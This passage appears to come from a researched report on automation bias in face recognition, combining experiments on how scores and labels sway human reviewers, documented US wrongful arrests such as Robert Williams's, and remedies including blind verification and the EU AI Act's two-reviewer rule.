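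In one search, the faces belonged to white men and the crime was armed robbery. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, and participants read that a higher score meant the algorithm had found a closer resemblance. The researchers paired the scores with the faces at random.

The other search concerned a robbery and showed black men. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate one of three backgrounds: recently paroled after convictions for similar crimes, already in prison when the robbery took place, or formerly in the US Coast Guard. In both searches, participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the suspect from 1 to 7 and then either chose one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

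| Information beside the face | Average resemblance rating | Share of all choices of a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants rated a face one point higher when its score was 98 than when it was 84, but they chose faces with each of the three scores almost equally often. Criminal records barely changed the resemblance ratings (the overall difference was just short of statistical significance), but people chose the man with similar convictions about twice as often as either of the others.

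The researchers conclude that both kinds of information interfered with the task. For scores, the evidence is limited to people's ratings of how alike the faces were. Only 110 people chose a candidate in that search, so the share choosing each candidate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on choices. The scores also always appeared in the same order, with 98 beside the first candidate and 84 beside the third, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a candidate's position. Police software commonly ranks candidates by score, so its users would be exposed to the influence of score and position together.

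It is also unclear why criminal records affected choices and scores did not. Stories may influence people more than numbers. But the two searches used faces of different races, and 69% of the participants were white, so the second search may have been harder for them and made them easier to influence.

Many participants read the details carelessly. Twenty-two chose the man who had been in prison during the robbery, perhaps because they noticed the word "prison" and not the dates. In a final check using six statements about the candidates, only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors. The researchers had planned to exclude those who did badly but kept everyone. They point out that effects are usually weaker when participants are inattentive and when, as in this study, the candidates do not look very much like the suspects.

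About 74% of participants accused an innocent man in the search with scores, and 57% did in the search with backgrounds. The experiment does not show how many of these errors the extra information caused, because nobody saw the faces without it.

### From a blurred still to an arrest in Detroit

Robert Williams's arrest is unusually well documented because his lawsuit made police records public. The details below come mainly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), in which his lawyers present his side of the case.

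In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security cameras never got a clear picture of his face. Five months later, a detective requested a face recognition search using a dark, blurred still from the video, which was the department's first step in the investigation. An analyst forwarded the request to the Michigan State Police, who sent back an "Investigative Lead Report" with one name on it, Robert Williams.

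The detective now had a single name instead of a list of candidates. The report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for them. The matching photograph came from an expired driver's licence. Michigan also had a newer licence photograph of Williams, but the search had not returned it as a likely match. This was a reason for doubt, because the newer photograph should probably have matched at least as well if Williams had been the thief.

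A second detective took over in May 2019. He put Williams's current licence photograph in a set of six and tried to show it to the shop's staff. No employee took part, including a salesperson who had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. The detective turned instead to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on video.

Another detective had told the consultant that face recognition had found a match. While both detectives stood beside her, she compared the six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams.

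The consultant had no memory of the thief, so she was matching faces from the same poor footage that the software had used. She knew that the software had found somebody. This was a less direct cue than the label "same" beside a pair of faces, since she may not have known which of the six photographs the software had selected. But she had good reason to expect the thief to be among them, and the search had supplied a face that resembled him.

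The detective requested a warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that a witness had picked Williams. He did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. The prosecutor and the magistrate had what looked like two separate pieces of evidence, though both came from the same video. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and children, and held him for 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020) describes this as the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a false face recognition match.

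### A "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon's lawyers describe a similar sequence in the lawsuit that the ACLU of Florida filed in June 2026. This account also comes from only one side, but it quotes the police records at several points.

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance video on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer.

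The investigator sent pictures to neighbouring police forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through FACES and replied, according to the investigator's notes, that they "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates the search had returned or their scores. As with any similarity score, 93% was not the probability that Dillon was the man in the video.

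That afternoon, the investigator called Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon recalls him saying that he had the mugshot and the surveillance video in front of him and was "convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The investigator's comparison is the closest counterpart in either case to the experiments with labels, because he had been told that the faces matched before he compared them himself.

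In January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, a search of number plate readers found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. The lawyers say the investigator then did nothing for six months before requesting a warrant.

In his warrant request, he mentioned the 93% match and said that the manager had picked the man identified by face recognition. He did not mention the number plate search, Dillon's denial, or how unlikely it was that Dillon was a regular customer at a restaurant 300 miles from his home. A judge signed the warrant, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

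### How a look-alike contaminates a witness line-up

The way police found Dillon made it likely that the manager in Jacksonville Beach would pick him even though he was innocent. Her choice might otherwise seem much better evidence than the consultant's in Detroit, because she had seen the suspect several times.

Police fill a line-up with photographs of people who resemble their suspect. If they found the suspect through a face search, he is there because he looks like the culprit. The others were chosen to look like the suspect, so they will usually resemble the culprit less. A witness who remembers the culprit's face will therefore tend to pick the suspect, even if he is innocent.

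The earlier example, in which detectives received 300 right names and 275 wrong ones, shows how much this can matter. Suppose police put each person in a line-up, and the witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is there. The witness might pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time if he came to police attention for a reason unrelated to his looks, but 40% of the time if he is a look-alike found by a search. These percentages are also invented.

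| How police found the suspects | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Chance that a suspect the witness picks is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a reason unrelated to looks | 180 | 14 | 93% |
| By a face search | 180 | 110 | 62% |

Before the line-up, the chance that the suspect is guilty is 52% in both rows. The witness's choice raises it a lot in the first row but only a little in the second. A detective who treats the choice as independent confirmation will think the case is much stronger than it is.

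This can happen even if the witness does not know about the search. The contamination comes from resemblance, so keeping the machine's result from the witness would not remove it. It differs from the effect of a label on a reviewer's criterion, but both influences may have been at work in Detroit, since the consultant knew that the software had found a match. According to the ACLU of Florida, more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knows of involved tainted line-ups.

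### A match that loses its source

Police can also confirm a wrong match themselves, without a witness. This happened to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whose case became public in April 2026. According to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect in a series of Maryland frauds to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph.

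The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but did not say who had run the search or how. In two other counties, police learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, although she had been in Oklahoma at the time of the frauds.

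Police in the second and third counties had little way of knowing that a machine had made the original match. Not knowing this may not have made the match less persuasive, since labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment influenced people about equally whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person. But it gave the detectives little reason to apply any warning about face recognition to the match. They also had reason to think that several people had independently reached the same conclusion, when all of them were relying on one search.

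In another, more recent bank fraud case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link Angela Lipps to their suspect. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. She spent nearly six months in jail before her release in December.

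Fargo's police department at first denied doing anything wrong, but in March 2026 its chief admitted errors in the investigation. Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million in September (Coen, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, 2026). In early December the city asked a federal judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

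### Anchoring or poor investigation

Police relied on a match in these cases, but nobody can tell from them how much of that reliance came from anchoring and how much from poor investigation. An experiment can compare people who saw a label with people who did not, but nobody knows what the investigator in Florida would have thought of Dillon's mugshot if a colleague had not told him about a 93% match. He might have been convinced anyway, since Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers accepted about one in five of the closest look-alikes without any label, even though they had clear photographs.

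Much of what went wrong was also a failure to check evidence other than faces. The participants in the experiments had only two photographs, but the detectives could have asked where the suspect was on the day of the crime. In several cases, they could have looked at the rest of the suspect's body. Yu and Wessler write that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms and the perpetrator did not, and that Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police were looking for.

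When a detective skips such checks, the record looks the same whether the cause was automation bias, in which the detective relies on the software's match, or haste or carelessness. James Craig, Detroit's police chief when officers arrested Robert Williams, blamed "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Both explanations may be true of the same investigation, since a match that seems certain gives a careless detective a reason to stop investigating.

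The known cases are also a one-sided sample. When a detective finds that the matched person was elsewhere and drops the lead, no arrest or lawsuit follows. The cases therefore cannot show how often police rely too heavily on matches, or whether officers who see a score do so more often than officers who see only a name.

### How many wrongful arrests

In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors. In April, Yu and Wessler named 14 people who had been wrongfully arrested. The ACLU's count reached 15 in June, after Jalil Richardson's case became public. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had brought Richardson from North Carolina on a false match and held him for nearly three months.

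None of these lists includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His case brings the total to at least 16.

The count rose from nine to 16 within a year, but nearly all of these arrests happened before 2026, and some took years to become public. Christopher Gatlin's 2021 arrest in St. Louis became public in 2025, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years to come to light.

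Other cases may never become public, because people often do not learn that software led police to them. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, police in Miami ran 2,500 face recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of the defendants were told about the technology.

The known errors are still few compared with the number of searches. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 a month, and New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But nobody has a full count of the errors, so the error rate is unknown.

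### Printed warnings and department rules

The report that named Robert Williams carried a notice in capital letters. It described the result as "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause to arrest", and added that police needed to investigate further. The words about a lead were highlighted in red. The second detective still called the result a "hit" in his warrant request.

Jacksonville Beach had a similar rule. Its general order, in force since 2022, calls FACES results "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely the results". According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence department's policy also treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

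An officer can follow the wording of such a rule and still arrest the wrong person. The detectives in Detroit and Jacksonville Beach did not act on the search result alone, since each also used a line-up. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably treat a line-up as the "identity determination" that the order required. The order did not specify which evidence counts as independent of the search, what image quality a search needs or what officers must disclose to a judge.

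Like the laboratory warnings, such a rule does not help anyone identify which results are wrong. A rule that directs police to particular evidence, such as phone records or proof of where the suspect was, could help them do this.

More detailed rules must also cover matches made before the rules took effect. Detroit had no face recognition policy when its detective requested the search in March 2019. Procedures introduced that April required a second person in the department to review each match, and a policy introduced in September prohibited searches for non-violent thefts. Nobody re-examined the match with Williams, and officers arrested him more than three months after the September policy took effect.

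The new policy did not prevent another wrongful arrest. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. The department then changed its rules on line-ups and face recognition, as MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports.

In 2024, Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and accepted further limits. Officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, as they did for Williams. They now also need evidence that does not depend on what the suspect looks like. Indiana has put a similar rule into state law.

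The settlement also covers what detectives and judges are told. Examiners must disclose anything that makes a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. Detroit also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Where no such agreement exists, courts may set the limits. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to go ahead. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officers from such suits. The ruling does not settle whether a line-up built around a match would corroborate it.

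## Changes to the screen, the order of decisions and the rules

A printed warning leaves the machine's answer visible to the reviewer. Other remedies change what the reviewer sees, when they see it, or how many people have to agree. Hiding the answer would end its influence, but reviewers would also lose its help. The other remedies have drawbacks too, because they reduce accuracy, take more time or require more staff.

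### Scores beside labels or instead of them

Most of the system's errors occur when the similarity score is close to the threshold, so reviewers who see the score could accept the label when it is far from the threshold and judge the faces themselves when it is close.

Carragher and Hancock tested this idea under favourable conditions in Experiment 1b. They kept the Surrey system's ranking of the pairs but changed their scores so that only the two wrongly labelled pairs in each set of 84 scored between 0.42 and 0.58, close to the threshold of 0.50. A reviewer who reversed the labels on those two pairs and accepted the labels on all the others would have made no errors.

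The 48 people who saw labels with scores averaged 86.6% correct, 11 points less than if they had accepted every label. Their sensitivity rose from 1.63 to 2.52, compared with 3.96 for the system. Carragher and Hancock had expected labels with scores to help less than labels alone, because people might overrule correct labels on pairs that scored close to the threshold, but they found no significant difference.

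Mueller and colleagues tested scores in place of labels in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs were mismatches. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale without help, then again with the system's answer, which was a score for 54 people and a label for 56. The researchers had explained the threshold to the people who saw scores.

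People who saw scores and people who saw labels improved by about the same amount and were equally good at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs. Those who saw scores became much more certain when a score was far from the threshold and changed their ratings little when it was close. The correlation between the score and the change in rating was 0.68 for match pairs and 0.63 for mismatch pairs. Those who saw labels changed their ratings about as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. They were also more inclined to answer "same", so they were more likely to miss a mismatch. Mueller and colleagues recommend that reviewers always see the score.

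The experiment supports that advice only in part. The system made no errors on these faces, so nobody had a wrong label to reject. It is also unclear whether the labels created the leaning towards "same". In a further experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without the system, after rating how similar the faces looked. They leaned towards "same" about as much as the people with labels had in their unaided answers, and significantly more than the people with scores. The scores may therefore have reduced a leaning that people would have had anyway.

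In their third experiment, Kokje and colleagues included wrong predictions for 12 of the 160 pairs. Showing similarity percentages raised average accuracy by 1.13 points, but helped only when the prediction was right. The published odds ratios imply that, for a typical participant and pair, accuracy rose from about 96% to 97% with right predictions and fell from about 70% to 64% with wrong ones, though the fall was not statistically significant. Participants were more certain when they saw the percentages but did not rate the system as more useful.

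These participants may not have known where the threshold was. In a later experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 77 people that the system labelled a pair a match when the percentage was above 60%. Participants always saw the label, and in half the trials they could also press a key to see the percentage. They did so for 12% of correctly labelled pairs and 20% of incorrectly labelled ones, so they seem to have had some sense of which labels were doubtful. After seeing the percentage, they followed the label less often, whether it was right or wrong. This significantly lowered accuracy on correctly labelled pairs but did not significantly raise it on incorrectly labelled ones.

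Scores are easy to display but take time to read. The airport security officers who saw extra details about an algorithm spent two seconds longer on each pair, which adds about 33 minutes per 1,000 pairs.

### Recording an answer before the label appears

A reviewer who decides before seeing the label has to examine the faces first. Recording this first answer also lets an employer count how often labels change people's minds, and in which direction. But the label can still mislead the reviewer, who sees it before making the final decision. Hua and colleagues' participants, for example, often changed their first answer to match a wrong label.

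Kokje and colleagues compared this order with the usual one. In their experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs with no label, 40 with the label beside the faces, and 40 in a decide-first condition, where the system's label appeared only if it contradicted the person's first answer. The person then decided again. Participants knew that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they were wrong. Across participants, every pair appeared in every condition.

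Final accuracy was 93.2% with the decide-first procedure and 92.3% with immediate labels, a difference that was not significant. The system alone was right on 92.5% of pairs. The next table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs.

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Label shown at once | First answer, before any label | Final answer in the decide-first condition |
|---|---|---|---|
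| 925 pairs the system got right | 56 | 98 | 40 |
| 75 pairs the system got wrong | 21 | 19 | 28 |
| All pairs | 77 | 117 | 68 |

Having people decide before seeing the system's label improved results where the system was right but worsened them where it was wrong. On a wrongly labelled pair, the second decision could only make results worse, because no label appeared to correct people who had made the same mistake as the system, while those who had answered correctly saw a label that gave them a reason to switch to the wrong answer.

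People used that second decision quite well. When a label contradicted them, they accepted it 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong labels than when they made errors. Kokje and colleagues conclude that showing labels later can reduce overreliance. That holds for cases where people saw a label contradict their answer, but overall they left more of the system's errors uncorrected than they did with immediate labels. This comparison is based on nine wrongly labelled pairs, with 258 answers in each condition.

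The procedure required a second decision when the reviewer and the system disagreed, which happened on about 15% of pairs. An employer could send these pairs to another reviewer instead of asking the same person to reconsider. In this experiment, that would have meant 154 extra reviews per 1,000 pairs, including 56 of the system's 75 errors. The other 19 errors would not have been sent to a second reviewer, because the first reviewer had made the same mistake.

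A milder version hides the label unless the reviewer asks for it. In the experiment where Kokje and colleagues let people request labels, overall accuracy was about the same as with automatic labels. The published odds ratios give these estimates for a typical participant and pair.

| | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label always shown | 96% | 69% |
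| Label available, not requested | 94% | 81% |
| Label requested | 97% | 62% |

People who did not see the label avoided some of its errors and missed some of its help. But the rows are not a fair comparison of the two policies, because people presumably asked for labels on the pairs they found hardest.

Experiments on tasks other than face matching have had mixed results on whether it helps people to decide before seeing a machine's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong advice lowered accuracy most when people received it before making their own judgement. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* found that people detected deepfakes equally well whether they received advice immediately or after a first evaluation.

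After people have seen a few dozen labels, those labels may also affect their first answers to new pairs. Mueller and colleagues had everybody rate each pair before seeing the system's answer to it. As the test went on, these first ratings shifted quickly towards "same" among people who saw labels and much more slowly among people who saw scores. Both groups knew that mismatches were rare, so the labels may have strengthened an expectation they already had.

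### Never showing the label

A reviewer who never sees any labels makes a judgement the system cannot have influenced. That judgement will also be less accurate on average, so the organisation needs a rule for combining it with the system's. The simplest rule is to accept a match only when both judgements are "same".

Such a rule catches more false matches but delays more genuine people. Sydney passport officers, who had ten seconds per photograph, rejected 6% of the valid ones. London's Heathrow Airport handled more than 235,000 international travellers a day in July 2023, according to Kokje and colleagues. If officers there worked without labels, spent ten seconds on each traveller and did as well as the Sydney officers, they would need about 650 hours a day and would wrongly stop about 14,000 genuine travellers.

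Kokje and colleagues suggest having people check only the pairs on which the system is uncertain. If 2% of Heathrow's travellers had scores near the threshold (an invented share), officers would check 4,700 a day, which would take about 13 hours of work. They could work without the system's label, which carries little information on borderline pairs.

The drawback is that nobody would review a false match with a high score. In tests by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers caught most of these errors, though a smaller share than at lower scores, and the share depended partly on the algorithm.

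### Averaging separate judgements

Averaging, or fusion, uses more information than a rule about "same" and "different" because it takes account of how certain each side is. The person rates each pair without seeing the system's answer. A formula then stretches the system's scores to fit the person's scale:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

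Suppose the system's scores run from −0.1 to 0.9 with a threshold of 0.4, and people use a scale from −3 (certainly different) to 3 (certainly the same). The rescaled score is then 6 × (score + 0.1) − 3, which puts the threshold at zero. An average above zero means "same". The pairs below are invented.

| Pair | System's score | Rescaled score | Person's rating | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
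| Two strangers who look alike | 0.45 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.85 | "Different", right |
| One person photographed ten years apart | 0.80 | 2.4 | −1 | 0.7 | "Same", right |
| Two strangers who look very alike | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | "Same", wrong |

In the top row, the system alone would have wrongly matched the strangers, but its score was close to the threshold and the person was fairly sure, so averaging their judgments gave the right answer. In the middle row, the person alone would have missed the match, but the system was much more certain, so the average was right again. In the bottom row, both made the same mistake, so averaging could not correct it.

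This method is older than modern face recognition. Carragher and Hancock trace it to work by O'Toole and colleagues in 2007. Phillips and other researchers tested it in 2018 with forensic examiners and neural networks. According to Kokje and colleagues, combining one examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. That test had only 20 pairs, so a perfect score does not imply perfect accuracy at work.

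When Phillips and colleagues averaged people's ratings with a machine's in their 2025 study, the benefit depended mainly on how close the two were in accuracy. For the 84 face pairs judged by 73 people, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the benefit was −0.90, so smaller gaps went with larger benefits. The researchers also reanalysed the 2018 test, which 184 people took. The table gives average areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 1 is perfect.

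| | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Machine averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Machine averaged only with people close enough to it, and used alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap accepted as "close enough" | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Two people chosen at random and averaged | 0.946 | 0.874 |

On the 20-pair test, averaging the machine's judgments with everybody's gave a slightly worse result than the machine alone. On the 84-pair test, averaging helped overall, but for about a quarter of people the combined accuracy was lower than the machine's, in the worst case 0.874. A plain average gives both sides equal weight, so a weak reviewer can make the combined result worse than that of a much better machine alone.

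Selecting people solved this problem, but the results probably overstate how well the method works. Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on each set of answers and then reported its performance on the same answers. The best cut-off was twice as large on one test as on the other, so an employer could not adopt either figure. It would have to test its own reviewers and system on pairs of known identity, then check the chosen cut-off on new pairs.

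Every pair needs a separate human rating. People had 30 seconds per pair in the 84-pair test, and at that rate one reviewer would need more than eight hours to rate 1,000 pairs. When a reviewer falls outside the cut-off, the selective method leaves the decision to the machine. That may be the most accurate choice, but it would not satisfy a rule that a person must confirm every match.

### Two reviewers under the EU's AI Act

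Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains such a rule. It covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of face recognition. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, and overrule or stop the systems. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

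A developer could perhaps meet this part of the Act with training and an on-screen notice. That would be a weak safeguard, since labels still influenced the students Fysh and Bindemann had warned.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover biometric verification, such as when a passport gate compares travellers only with their own passports.

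The two-person rule also has a broad exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm. Article 26 of the Act bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on somebody based solely on a search of recorded images. Like the American police rules, it does not specify how much other evidence is enough.

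None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

### Is a second reviewer independent?

The Act requires separate checks but does not require the reviewers to work without seeing the system's answer. Its introductory recitals allow the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers, and say it may be enough for the system's log to record both checks. Two people could therefore comply while looking at the same faces with the same label on the screen.

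We can roughly estimate the effect of that from the error rates that Carragher, Sturman and Hancock measured with and without labels, assuming that the same rates apply to identifications, that two reviewers must both agree, and that their errors are unrelated.

| | Wrong identifications that pass | Right identifications that at least one reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the label | 44% | 7% |
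| Two reviewers with the label | 19% | 13% |
| One reviewer without the label | 22% | 18% |
| Two reviewers without the label | 5% | 32% |

Two reviewers who see the label would stop only slightly more wrong identifications than one reviewer who doesn't, at twice the staff cost. Two reviewers who don't see it would stop nearly all the wrong identifications, but they would also reject about a third of the correct ones. An organisation could accept that if a rejection only meant further investigation, as it should in most police searches, but it would be much harder to accept at a busy border.

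The figures for two reviewers are too optimistic because they treat the reviewers' errors as independent. Some faces fool almost everybody, and a look-alike that deceives nine reviewers in ten will get past two of them 81% of the time, even if they never speak to each other. Seeing the same label gives both reviewers another common cause of error, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match has more reason to agree.

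A separate second opinion is still valuable. On the 20-pair test, individuals averaged 0.796. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the certainty ratings of two randomly chosen people who had judged the faces independently, the average score rose to 0.874. However, a rule that both people must say "same" would not produce this improvement in the same way, because it discards the certainty ratings.

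### Independent review in forensic work

Forensic examiners have more time than border officers and more elaborate procedures for checking one another's work. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidelines for the profession, recommends a four-step method. The examiner analyses each image separately, compares the two, evaluates how strongly the similarities and differences suggest the same person or different people, and passes the case to another examiner for verification.

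Verification protects best against a shared mistake when it is blind, so that the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. If a database search found the face, the second examiner should also not know how the software ranked or scored it. When both examiners know that the software ranked a candidate first with a high score, that result can still influence them both, even if neither knows the other's conclusion.

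In 2015, Itiel Dror and other forensic researchers set out a related procedure, linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners receive information. The examiner studies the crime scene image and records its features before seeing the suspect's photograph. The examiner must document any later change to that record, so a reader can tell whether they noticed a scar in the crime scene image before or after seeing one on the suspect.

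Police could apply the same principle to a candidate list. Before opening the list, an examiner would describe the face in the surveillance image and note which parts are too blurred to judge. The software would then show the candidates in random order without scores, names or criminal records. Removing the scores and ranking would discard some useful information, since the highest-ranked face is more likely to be the right one. The examiner would also have to study more candidates with equal care. A supervisor could restore the ranking after the examiner has recorded a conclusion.

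No published experiment appears to have tested this full procedure with face recognition results. Its main drawback would be time, since a blind second examination takes about as long as the first. A laboratory without time for one in every case could reserve it for conclusions that two images show the same person, because those are the ones that can lead to a wrongful arrest.
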